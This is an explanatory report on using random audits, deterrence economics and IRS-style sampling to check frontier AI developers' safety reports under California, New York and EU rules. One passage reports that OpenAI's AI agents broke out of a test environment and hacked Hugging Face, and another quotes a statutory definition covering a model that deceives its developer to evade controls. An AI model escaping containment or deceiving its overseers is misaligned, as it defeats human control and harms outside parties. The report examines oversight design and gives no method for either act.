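# Random audits and statistical sampling for checking what AI developers report about safety

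## What AI developers report, and what an audit by sample is

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, choose the safeguards and write up the results. Until recently they did all of this voluntarily. Laws in California and the European Union now require them to publish some of this information and send some of it to officials, and a New York law will do the same from January 1, 2027. A self-report is any safety information that a developer produces about itself, such as a risk report, a test result or an incident notice.

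In an audit, someone other than the author of a self-report checks it against underlying records or fresh tests. In most fields where audits are routine, auditors examine only a small part of what they could. Tax agencies examine a small share of returns, and financial auditors examine a small share of a company's transactions. They infer the condition of the rest from the sample, or rely on the risk of a check to encourage honest reporting. Whether this method could work for AI developers depends partly on what they have to report.

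### The reporting duties in late 2026

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, has served as the template for other American states. According to AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

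The statute requires those larger companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company assesses catastrophic risk, at what thresholds it acts, how it uses outside assessors, and how it guards its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The statute defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

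The developer also publishes a transparency report with each new model. A large developer's report includes summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far third parties took part. A large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they have to explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. An auditor with the right of access could therefore compare the original with the public text.

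New York's law follows California's closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and that office can write rules that require more. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists with the other two.

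*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) puts the threshold in the EU's AI Act at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act covers any model deployed in the EU that reaches this threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Most large developers meet their duties under the Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each new model. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance by other means.

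All three regimes require notice when something goes wrong, with different clocks:

| Regime | Recipient | Deadline for an incident notice |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
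| EU, Code of Practice | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Both American laws shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the notice then goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The European notices must contain more, including an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events and what the signatory has done in response. Signatories must also submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the matter.

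### Why officials cannot simply believe the reports

The developer holds nearly all the evidence. It ran the tests, keeps the logs, and employs most of the people who can interpret them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how, under SB 53, the state trusts companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get the means to verify what the companies claim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before the law passed, first outlined this approach, under the motto "trust but verify".

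So far, the rules for what developers must report are better developed than the means of checking those reports. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and lets the Attorney General sue over violations, but it does not require audits of developers. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes the state's current transparency duties as mainly disclosures that developers write themselves. European officials have more powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026).

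The developer also gains from a favourable account. A reassuring report helps a model get released and calms customers, investors and legislators, whereas an alarming one can delay a product or become evidence in a lawsuit. These incentives do not prove that any particular company shades its reports, but a reader who has only the report cannot tell whether the model is safe or just well presented. The California report made a comparison with tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, and concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes this passage in arguing for mandatory third-party checks.

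Reporting duties may not cover the internal records that show what a company knew. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months earlier, according to a New York Times account relayed by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The newspaper drew partly on internal emails, and the public learned of the ignored concerns from its reporting.

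Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state judged the same break-in to fall below SB 53's threshold for a mandatory notice. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain this. Three of its four branches require death, bodily injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore comply fully with the law without reporting a serious event. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would widen incident reporting, but they are not yet law.

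Judgement calls can also change a result substantially without anyone writing a false sentence. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's published safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused during a capability test, it might have lacked the ability or had it and declined. OpenAI made the cautious choice and counted refusals as successes at the task. A competitor that counted them as failures would have reported a less dangerous model from identical test runs. Martino Lena argues that the European Code names the stages at which developers must disclose information but mostly lets them decide what is relevant. An auditor needs a standard to compare such a report with before calling it wrong.

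### Ticket inspection as a model

Many railways let passengers board without passing a ticket gate and send inspectors to check tickets on some trains. This system uses most of the ideas an audit scheme needs.

The audit probability, p, is the chance that a given trip, or in other settings a given report, firm or record, is audited in a given period. If a ticket inspector checks one trip in twenty, p is 0.05. The detection probability, d, is the chance that an audit finds a violation when there is one. Suppose d is 0.8, because a hurried inspector may glance at an expired pass and wave it through. The penalty, F, is what a caught violator loses, here a $100 fine. The gain, G, is what the violator gets by cheating and keeps even if caught, here the $3 fare, since the passenger has had the ride either way.

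For a passenger who cares only about expected money, fare-dodging does not pay when

p × d × F ≥ G.

This is the deterrence condition. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4, more than the fare, so the calculating passenger buys a ticket. If inspectors become careless and spot only half of the bad tickets, the left side drops to $2.50 and the same passenger stops paying, even though the railway runs as many inspections as before. An AI auditor who reads a developer's test summary but never opens the logs would be similarly careless.

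The railway also has to decide which trains to inspect. It can use random selection, drawing trains by lottery with known chances, or risk-based selection, choosing trains where something looks wrong or where an error would matter most, such as late trains on a line known for fare-dodging. Inspectors using risk-based selection will usually catch more people per hour, but their catch rate describes only the late trains on that line, and passengers who work out the pattern can travel at other times.

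The sampling unit is what the railway draws in its lottery. It could be a train, a carriage or a single passenger. The choice matters because a hundred passengers from one carriage provide less information about the network than a hundred passengers from a hundred trains. For AI developers, the unit might be a whole firm, one risk report, one test run or one log entry. The sampling frame is the list from which the units are drawn. If the railway uses its timetable as the frame but also runs unlisted holiday trains, inspectors will never board those trains, however fair the lottery. An auditor in California who drew cases from the state's file of mandatory incident notices would have the same problem with the Hugging Face episode, because an event below the reporting threshold need not be in the file.

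### Three jobs for a sample

Ticket inspections can deter fare-dodging before the inspector arrives, when passengers decide whether to buy a ticket, so an inspection that finds no fare-dodgers may be a sign of success. Deterrence depends on there being a penalty and on passengers being unsure whether they will be inspected that day. The railway doesn't need to know how much fare-dodging there is for inspections to deter it.

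Random checks can measure how many passengers travel without paying, even if nobody is fined. If inspectors check 1,000 passengers at random and 40 have no valid ticket, the railway can estimate that about 4% travel without paying, with a margin of error of a little over one percentage point. The estimate would be about as precise for a network of ten million passengers as for one of a hundred thousand, since precision depends mostly on the size of the sample. Selection must be random because the railway can generalize from the sample to all passengers only if it knows their chances of being selected. Any violations that inspectors miss, such as invalid passes they wrongly accept, make the estimate too low.

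A sample can also support a judgement about one firm's records. For example, a private company that operates trains might send the transport ministry 50,000 records of brake safety checks. To decide whether it can rely on this file, the ministry sets a tolerable rate, which is the highest share of faulty records it will accept. It then draws some records at random and compares each with workshop evidence. If the sampled records match the evidence, the ministry can conclude, with a stated risk of being wrong, that the share of faulty records in the file is no higher than the tolerable rate. This conclusion doesn't extend to other railways, and the sample could easily miss a single forged record that hides a dangerous train.

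### A hundred million returns and six signatures

Tax agencies made sampling familiar. The US Internal Revenue Service receives well over a hundred million individual income tax returns a year, so it can audit a small fraction of them and still have thousands of cases to estimate from. Few taxpayers can predict whether their own return will be audited.

Frontier AI has nothing like that population. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that six companies signed the voluntary safety accord the White House announced in September 2026, including Nvidia, which is known chiefly for its chips. A regulator who picked one of those firms at random each year would leave the other five unchecked, and a clean result for that firm would reveal very little about the others. It might be simpler to check all six. Each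 firm, though, has more test runs, log entries and internal messages than any team of auditors could read in full, so sampling records may make more sense than sampling companies.

Four positions follow from these facts. One favours random audits to deter misreporting, and another favours them to measure how much misreporting there is. A third would sample records inside each firm, as financial auditors do. The last would check every developer, either through audits at fixed intervals or through continuous supervision, in which officials assigned to one firm have broad access to its information and discretion to act. The positions differ on whether audits change what people report, whether auditors find the violations, whether the penalties are large enough to matter, and whether sampling can work at all with so few developers.

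## The case for random audits: how audit chance and penalty size produce honest reports

Economists who favour random audits usually start with cost. An audit takes skilled people and time, while a fine costs the authority very little. An agency that can check only a few reports may therefore still deter false ones if the penalty is large enough. Since the 1960s, researchers have set out when this should work and how large the penalty has to be.

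### Trading audits for fines

The argument dates from a 1968 essay by Gary Becker, reprinted in a 1974 collection as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice. In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the value of each possible outcome to that person, weighted by its probability) exceeds that of the best other use of the same time and money. Offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, and the model doesn't need to assume they have a special psychology. Raising either the chance of conviction or the punishment makes an offence less attractive.

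Raising the chance of conviction costs society more than raising the fine, because more convictions require more police, judges and courtrooms, while a fine, apart from the cost of collecting it, only moves money from the offender to the public. If offenders care only about how much they lose on average, the state can halve the chance of conviction and double the fine, and they will commit as many offences as before while the state spends less on catching them. Since the state can repeat this step, Becker concluded that, for offenders like these, it should push the probability towards zero and raise the fine to match. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, restate the argument with the limit that the fine cannot exceed what the offender owns.

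When the offence is a false report, Becker's trade-off takes the form of the deterrence condition from the railway example: the average loss, p × d × F, must be at least the gain, G. Rearranged, the condition gives the lowest audit probability at which misreporting stops paying:

p = G / (d × F).

If G is $100, F is $400 and auditors find half of the violations in the reports they audit, p must reach 100 / (0.5 × 400) = 0.5, so the authority has to audit half of all reports. With a fine of $1,000, it has to audit only one in five. The table gives the audit probability that makes a $100 lie unprofitable for several fines and two levels of auditing skill.

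| Penalty (F) | Auditors find half of violations (d = 0.5) | Auditors find nine in ten (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | No audit rate is enough | 0.74 |
| $400 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| $1,000 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| $5,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With a $150 fine and careless auditors, a misreporter who is audited every time loses $75 on average but keeps $100. More audits of the same quality can't fix this. The authority has to raise the fine or train its auditors, though raising the fine can be quicker. Doubling the detection chance d has the same effect on the required audit rate as doubling the fine F.

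### The taxpayer's gamble

In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax. Sandmo's later review of the field, *An Evasive Topic*, compares the taxpayer in their model to an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. Declared income is the safe asset, because the taxpayer knows what tax is due on it. Hidden income is the risky one, because it goes untaxed if the agency doesn't discover it but is charged a penalty rate higher than the ordinary tax rate if the agency does.

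If the tax rate is t and the penalty rate is θ, hiding a dollar saves t for certain and costs θ with probability p. In this model, the agency finds hidden income whenever it audits, so d is 1. The taxpayer hides some income when t is greater than p × θ. This is the reverse of the deterrence condition, with t as the gain and θ as the penalty.

Shlomo Yitzhaki corrected one feature of the model in 1974. Allingham and Sandmo had set the penalty as a share of the hidden income, so a higher tax rate made each hidden dollar more profitable and left the penalty where it was. Yitzhaki set it as a share of the unpaid tax. An evader whom the agency catches then owes the tax plus a surcharge of s times the tax, which makes θ equal to t × (1 + s). The tax rate now appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Evading a dollar of tax pays, on average, whenever

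p × (1 + s) < 1.

With a surcharge of 100%, evasion pays unless the chance of discovery is at least one half. Sandmo works through this case and puts realistic audit frequencies well below one in ten. At an audit rate of 5%, the surcharge would have to be 1,900%. (Most taxpayers are more honest than this arithmetic implies.)

The correction also changed what the theory predicts about tax rates. A higher rate no longer improves the odds of the gamble, but it leaves the taxpayer poorer, and poorer people are usually more cautious. The economists Piolatto and Rablen explain that, on that assumption, the model predicts less evasion when tax rates rise, which most readers find odd. The cancelling is useful for designing penalties, though. If the law sets the fine as a multiple of the gain, the authority can choose its audit rate without knowing in advance how much each party stands to gain. *Optimally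 Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of China's export control authority, which fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. If the turnover were all gain and every audit found the violation, an audit rate of 20% would be enough with the lowest fine and 10% with the highest. The authority would still have to measure the gain afterwards, which is easier for a shipment of goods than for the commercial benefit of a reassuring safety report.

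This arithmetic assumes that people count only expected money. Many are risk-averse, so they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. Risk aversion strengthens the case for rare audits with large fines. Suppose a trader has $1,100 and values wealth by its square root, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A false report would bring in $100, and an audit catches a false report half the time. The authority audits 45% of reports if the fine is $400, or 18% if it is $1,000, which is slightly too few in either case to satisfy the deterrence condition. The average loss from lying is $90 either way, so anyone who counts only expected money would lie.

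Under the $400 fine the trader lies too, because lying has an expected utility of 33.21 and honesty has 33.17. Under the $1,000 fine, the expected utility of lying drops to 32.80, and the trader reports honestly because the extra $100 from lying doesn't make up for a 9% risk of ending up with $200.

Risk aversion gives an authority only limited help. Sandmo points out that whether a taxpayer hides any income at all does not depend on their attitude to risk. Hiding a single dollar risks almost nothing, so even a timid person will do it if the expected gain is positive, and risk aversion limits only how much they hide. It should therefore deter a lie that can't be scaled down, such as a false claim to have run a test, better than it deters slightly misstating many small figures.

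Criminals may not be risk-averse. Becker cited research on seven felonies in which offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his theory, such people are attracted to risk. A rare, heavy fine deters them less than a frequent, moderate one with the same average, so his advice to push the chance of conviction towards zero no longer applies to them. A large company's attitude to risk is hard to judge, because its shareholders can spread their money over many firms and hardly notice one fine, while the executives who sign its reports may have their careers at stake.

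### Why a lottery can beat a rule

An auditor usually reads a report before deciding whether to check it, so the chance of an audit can depend on what the report claims, rather than being the same for every report as assumed so far. In 1979 Robert Townsend analysed this choice in a model of "costly state verification", in which an investor funds a project but only the entrepreneur sees how much it earns. The investor can pay for an inspection to find out.

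If inspections have to follow a fixed rule, the best contract in Townsend's model looks like ordinary debt. The entrepreneur owes a set amount, and the investor inspects only when the entrepreneur says she can't pay it. An entrepreneur who can pay gains nothing by claiming she can't, because the claim always leads to an inspection. Townsend also showed by example that random inspections can do better than a fixed rule.

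The lottery saves money because an agency can keep claimants honest without auditing all of them. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims of poverty, each audit costs $50, a false claim is worth $100, the fine is $1,000 and auditors detect half of the false claims they check. If the agency audits every claim, a liar expects to lose $500, five times the gain. If it audits one claim in five at random, a liar still expects to lose $100, which equals the gain, and the agency spends $10,000 on audits instead of $50,000. The agency has to keep the draw secret, because the other 800 claimants could lie safely if they knew they had not been picked.

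A fixed cut-off also encourages some people to under-report. If an agency audits every tax return that declares less than $30,000 of income and no others, people who earn $80,000 can report exactly $30,000 without being audited. The debt contract avoids this problem only because everyone above the cut-off pays the same amount and so has no reason to lie. When a tax rises with income, they do have a reason, so the chance of an audit needs to fall gradually as declared income rises.

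Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, derived such a scheme. In their model, someone wants to extract money from a person whose wealth he can't see but can verify at a cost. He may use only monetary incentives and may never end up paying the other person. In the efficient schemes, wealthier people pay more and are less likely to be audited. Audits are random and are followed by rebates.

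A simple tax with three brackets shows why the audit chances fall. People in the bottom bracket pay nothing, those in the middle pay $50, and those at the top pay $100. The fine for a false return is $400, and auditors find half of the false returns.

- Nobody gains by claiming to belong to the top bracket, so the agency can leave those returns alone.
- A rich person who claims to be in the middle saves $50. The agency has to audit 50 / (0.5 × 400), or 25%, of middle returns.
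- A rich person who claims to be at the bottom saves $100, so the agency has to audit half of the bottom returns. This rate also deters people in the middle, who would save only $50.

The agency concentrates its audits on the reports that would bring a liar the largest gain. It still audits them at random, and no more often than it needs to. In an earlier version by Border and Sobel, the US tax agency likewise audits people more often when they declare lower incomes.

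The rebates look stranger, since they hand money to people who have done nothing except tell the truth. They make sense once the fine has reached its ceiling. What deters a liar is the gap between failing an audit and passing one, and if the agency can't make failure any worse, it can still make passing better. Suppose anyone who passes an audit receives a reward, R. An honest reporter expects p × R. A misreporter gets the same reward if the audit misses the lie but loses F if the audit finds it. Honesty is then at least as profitable when

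p × d × (F + R) ≥ G.

With a gain of $100, a fine of $400 and d at 0.5, a reward of $100 lowers the required audit rate from 50% to 40%. The agency pays each honest reporter $40 on average, and it can recover the money by charging everyone a little more at the start. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png reached a similar result in 1989 for taxpayers and insurance customers. They found that in very general circumstances the best policy is to audit some reports at random and reward the people whose reports prove true. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025) identified a narrower class of schemes that performs just as well as Border and Sobel's, and worked out the order in which the authority should use its incentives.

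For AI, a rule might require developers to label each new model "low risk" or "high risk", with a "high risk" label delaying the release at a cost of $100 million. A developer with a dangerous model would save that much by labeling it "low risk". If the penalty is $400 million and auditors detect half of the false labels they audit, the authority has to audit half of the "low risk" reports to cancel the expected gain from lying. It doesn't need to check the "high risk" reports, because a developer has little reason to invent a danger that would delay its own product. If a developer that passed an audit received something worth $100 million, such as a faster review of its next model, an audit rate of 40% would be enough.

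Auditing only the developers that admit to a problem would give them one more reason to deny it, and this allocation avoids that. Regulators may still find it unnatural, since a company that admits to a problem seems the obvious place to send auditors, and a high-risk model does need close attention for safety.

These schemes depend on an authority that carries out the audits it announces. Once everyone reports honestly, an audit costs money and finds nothing, and outsiders can hardly tell whether an auditor is following a random policy, as Pollrich (2017) notes in *Mediated audits*. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, describe the same tension when one AI model checks another's answers. Stronger penalties improve the answers, which reduces the reward for checking them.

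### A discount for confession

A false report usually conceals something, such as an accident or a failed test, that the authority would prefer to be told about than have to discover. Kaplow and Shavell showed how a lower penalty for people who report their own violations can encourage them to come forward without weakening deterrence. Many American laws already have this structure. Hit-and-run statutes, for example, generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident.

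In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority charges anyone who confesses to a violation a fixed sum, r, and does not examine them. It examines everyone else with probability p and imposes the full fine, F, if it finds a violation. Examinations never err in their main model, but if an examination detects a violation only with probability d, a violator who stays silent pays p × d × F on average. The authority sets r at or just below this amount. Violators then prefer to confess, and because a violation costs them about as much as before, no more people commit one.

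The offer can considerably reduce the number of audits needed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms commit a violation, the fine is $1,000, the agency audits 20% of firms, and auditors find half of the violations at the firms they audit. Without the offer, the agency audits 200 firms and uncovers about 30 violations. With r at $100, or a dollar less, all 300 violators report themselves. The agency then audits 20% of the remaining 700 firms, which is 140 audits, and knows of ten times as many violations. The firms that confess also pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine, which matters if they dislike risk.

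The discount has to be large when audits are rare. If the audit rate in this example fell to 2%, silence would cost a violator $10 on average, and a firm would confess only if confessing cost no more than that. Filing an incident notice can also bring an AI developer losses that no regulator sets, such as those from lawsuits, departing customers and bad publicity. If those losses exceed the expected cost of silence, the developer won't file a notice even if the authority waives the entire fine, and the authority will have to raise p, d or F.

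The penalty for lying also has to be larger than the penalty for whatever the lie conceals. *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* concerns offenders who plead poverty to escape a fine. The best fine for a false plea equals the original fine divided by the audit probability. If the original fine is $100 and the authority checks one plea in five, a false plea should carry a $500 fine. If a law punished a false safety report no more severely than the lapse it concealed, a developer could expect a lower penalty from lying than from reporting honestly, unless it was certain to be audited.

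### How many audits are enough

The models so far cover one reporter at a time. Das and colleagues study a whole population of reporters, such as applicants for a state benefit. They make the pessimistic assumption that, where more than one stable pattern of behaviour is possible, the reporters settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

In their simplest example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. A false claim gains 1, so the critical audit rate under the deterrence condition is one quarter. If the authority audits slightly more than a quarter of the high claims, everyone is honest, but if it audits slightly less, every applicant in the lower group lies. That small reduction in auditing lowers the authority's net benefit, after payments and audit costs, from almost 1.9 to 0.25.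 Real people would presumably respond less abruptly, but an authority that doesn't know the exact gain or penalty has good reason to audit somewhat more than its best estimate requires.

Higher penalties allow fewer audits here, as in Becker's model. If the penalty doubles, the authority can halve its audit rates and get the same behaviour at a lower cost.

With a limited audit budget, the chance that a high claim is audited depends on how many people lie, which Becker's reasoning about a single offender doesn't account for. Suppose the example has 1,000 applicants and the authority can carry out 200 audits. If everyone is honest, only 500 people make the high claim, and each faces a 40% chance of an audit. That is well above the critical 25%, so everyone has reason to stay honest. But if all 1,000 make the high claim, each faces only a 20% chance, and the liars have reason to keep lying.

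Das and colleagues prove that universal lying of this kind remains a stable outcome under any audit policy unless the budget exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the number of applicants multiplied by the extra gain from the top claim over the next one down, divided by the penalty for a false top claim. In the example, it is 1,000 × 1/4 = 250 audits. If the authority could count on honesty, it would need only about half as many, roughly 125, to check a quarter of 500 claims. With more than 250, it can rule out mass lying by promising to move its whole budget to the high claims whenever too many people make them. An audit office therefore needs enough capacity to respond to mass lying, even if that never happens.

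They also ask whether an authority that pays for each audit, with no cap on the number, should wait for all the reports and then set its audit rates according to how many people made each claim. Under two conditions, rates announced in advance work just as well, though they still differ from one claim to another. The first condition is that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments from one claim to the next. The second is that no single report noticeably changes the tally, which is easily true for a population of millions but not for a group of six companies. Das and colleagues leave finite groups, and audits that can miss a violation, as open problems.

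In their simulations, when most applicants deserve the top payment, the best policy often lets everyone claim it, because finding the few liars costs more than they take. That is sensible for a benefits office that loses a modest sum on each false claim. If a single false safety report could hide a catastrophic risk, the same calculation would have to treat missing it as a very large loss, and would then favour far more audits.

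### Small violations and honest mistakes

Becker noted that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but severely punished those they convicted. He thought public budgets explained this, because spending on police is visible while harsher sentences seem free. He also suggested that judges and juries might refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. If so, d falls as F rises, and a legislature that doubles a fine gets less than double the deterrence.

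Another criticism is that very large fines can leave someone who has already broken a rule with no reason to stop at a small offence. Economists call such a reason marginal deterrence. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, argued that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Suppose a violator has a 10% chance of detection and the fine for any false report is $1,000. A firm that has told a lie worth $20 already faces an expected fine of $100. If it enlarges the lie until it is worth $100, the expected fine is still $100.

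The authority can fix this without extra audits. If it fines the small lie $200 and the large one $1,000, the expected losses are $20 and $100. Neither lie is then profitable, and moving from the small lie to the large one adds as much to the expected loss as to the gain. Stigler's own rule is that expected penalties should rise with the gain, so that a larger offence never brings a net profit over a smaller one. The state can also pursue large offences more persistently, so that the chance of detection rises along with the fine. His criticism therefore rules out setting every fine at the maximum, but not using random audits with graduated penalties.

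Honest error is harder to deal with. Auditors sometimes find a violation where there is none, and a reporter can make a false statement by mistake. Stigler observed that punishing the innocent also encourages the guilty, because it narrows the difference between their prospects. To see by how much, let e be the chance that an audit condemns an honest report. Honesty then costs p × e × F on average, and the deterrence condition becomes

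p × (d − e) × F ≥ G.

With a gain of $100, a fine of $1,000, d at 0.5 and e at 0.1, the required audit rate rises from 20% to 25%, and an honest firm loses an average of $25 per report. A larger fine doesn't change this average, because the authority will audit less often, but fewer firms bear larger losses. At a fine of $10,000, the authority audits 2.5% of reports, and one honest reporter in 400 loses $10,000. Firms that fear this may add so many qualifications that their reports become unusable, or disclose only what the law requires. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats both errors and marginal deterrence as standard extensions of the theory, so economists who recommend large fines have long known of these difficulties.

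The usual remedy is to reserve heavy penalties for deliberate falsehood. The good-faith exception in California's SB 53 moves in this direction. Such an exception lowers e, but it also lowers d, because some guilty firms will escape when the authority has to prove what they knew. Suppose a stricter standard of proof eliminated wrongful findings in the example above but reduced d from 0.5 to 0.3. With a $1,000 fine, the authority would then have to audit a third of all reports instead of a quarter. Honest firms would no longer lose the $25, and the public would pay for the additional audits.

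## The case for random selection as measurement: the IRS research audits

To set an audit rate from the deterrence condition, an authority needs to know roughly how many people misreport and how much they gain. Ordinary audits are poor evidence on both points, because auditors pick reports that show signs of trouble and learn nothing about the rest. Supporters of random audits as measurement think this gap alone justifies checking some reports at random, even if the checks deter nobody. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run such audits on and off since the 1960s.

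### From the 1963 returns to the National Research Program

The IRS ran its Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program every few years, starting with tax returns for 1963 and ending with those for 1988. In a typical round, the agency selected about 50,000 individual returns at random. Examiners asked each taxpayer to prove every line, including lines nobody doubted. Some people had to produce a marriage certificate, or birth certificates for the children they claimed.

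For 1995 the IRS planned its largest round yet, with about 153,000 returns from businesses as well as individuals. Members of Congress and tax professionals objected to the burden on taxpayers, and the agency was facing budget cuts. The IRS postponed the round indefinitely in October 1995 and never held it. For more than a decade, its newest random sample drawn from all individual returns was the one for 1988.

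The replacement, the National Research Program, started with returns for 2001. To make the audits less burdensome, examiners first compared each return with information the IRS already held, such as employers' wage reports, and asked taxpayers mainly about the items this information could not confirm. The audits remain thorough. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes them as close to line-by-line, whereas an ordinary audit covers a few specific issues.

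GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the approximate size of each year's sample:

| Tax year of the returns | Research audits | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First sample |
| 2006 | 12,800 | IRS starts combining three years of samples into one estimate |
| 2007–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | |
| 2016 | 3,400 | IRS cuts the sample to save money |
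| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method, half with AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI models only, during a pandemic backlog |
| 2021 | 4,000 | |

### Separate lotteries and weights

The IRS sorts returns into groups, or strata, by characteristics such as reported income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits, and draws a separate random sample from each group. This method, called stratified sampling, lets the agency sample a larger share of the returns in groups where errors are large or vary a lot.

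Suppose a country has 900,000 employees and 100,000 self-employed people, and its tax agency can afford 1,000 research audits. It audits 500 people from each group and finds an average of $100 in unpaid tax among the employees and $3,000 among the self-employed. The plain average over the 1,000 audits is $1,550, and multiplying it by the million people in both groups gives $1.55 billion of unpaid tax nationwide. This estimate is far too high because self-employed people make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the population.

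Weights correct for this. Each audited employee stands for 1,800 people (900,000 divided by 500), and each audited self-employed person stands for 200. The estimate is then

(500 × 1,800 × $100) + (500 × 200 × $3,000) = $90 million + $300 million = $390 million.

A single lottery would also give a correct estimate on average, but it would draw only about 100 self-employed people, even though the self-employed owe most of the missing tax. If unpaid tax has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ) of $500 among employees and $10,000 among the self-employed, a single lottery gives a margin of error of about $205 million either way. Two separate lotteries reduce it to about $96 million. The agency would need roughly 4,600 audits to match that with a single lottery.

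### How much tax is missing, and where

The research audits are best known for their use in estimating the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe for a year and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. GAO reports that for 2014–2016, taxpayers owed about $3.3 trillion a year and paid about $2.8 trillion of it on time. The gap averaged $496 billion a year, of which the IRS expected to collect $68 billion later. The largest component was $278 billion of income tax that individuals underreported, an estimate based on the research audits. Almost half of that amount is a statistical correction for what examiners missed.

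The breakdown may be more useful to policymakers than the total. Taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when an employer withholds tax and reports their pay to the IRS, but about 55% when nobody else reports the income, as with much of what sole proprietors earn. Examiners found that roughly 65% of sole proprietors understated their business income, by an average of about $13,500, while 7.5% overstated it. Of the 1.9 million taxpayers who reported a loss or no income, about 37% had some, which fits Border and Sobel's advice that an authority should look hardest at those who declare least. The IRS could not have learned these shares from its ordinary audits, which cover only the returns that looked wrong.

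The tax gap estimate has weaknesses. It leaves out tax on illegal income. The IRS publishes no margin of error for the total, and it can't say how much of the gap comes from deliberate evasion rather than honest mistakes. The estimates also take years, because the agency has to wait for returns, complete the audits and check the data. The estimate for 2014–2016 came out in October 2022.

In October 2024 the IRS published a newer figure of $696 billion for 2022. Barry Johnson, who set up the agency's current research programme, explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS calculated it by adjusting the audits of 2014–2016 returns to the filing patterns of 2022. The result implies that people paid 85% of their tax on time, the same share as in 2014–2016. But projections of this kind generally assume that people in each group comply as much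 as before, so the matching percentage is little evidence that taxpayers' honesty has held steady.

### The scoring formula and what it cannot learn from itself

The IRS also uses the research audits to choose returns for ordinary audits. Staff use the results to fit a formula, the Discriminant Function, which combines entries on a return into a score that separates returns with large errors from those without. A new return with a high score is more likely to get an ordinary audit. Henderson and colleagues note that the IRS has kept the results of ordinary audits out of both this formula and its estimate of how much individuals misreport.

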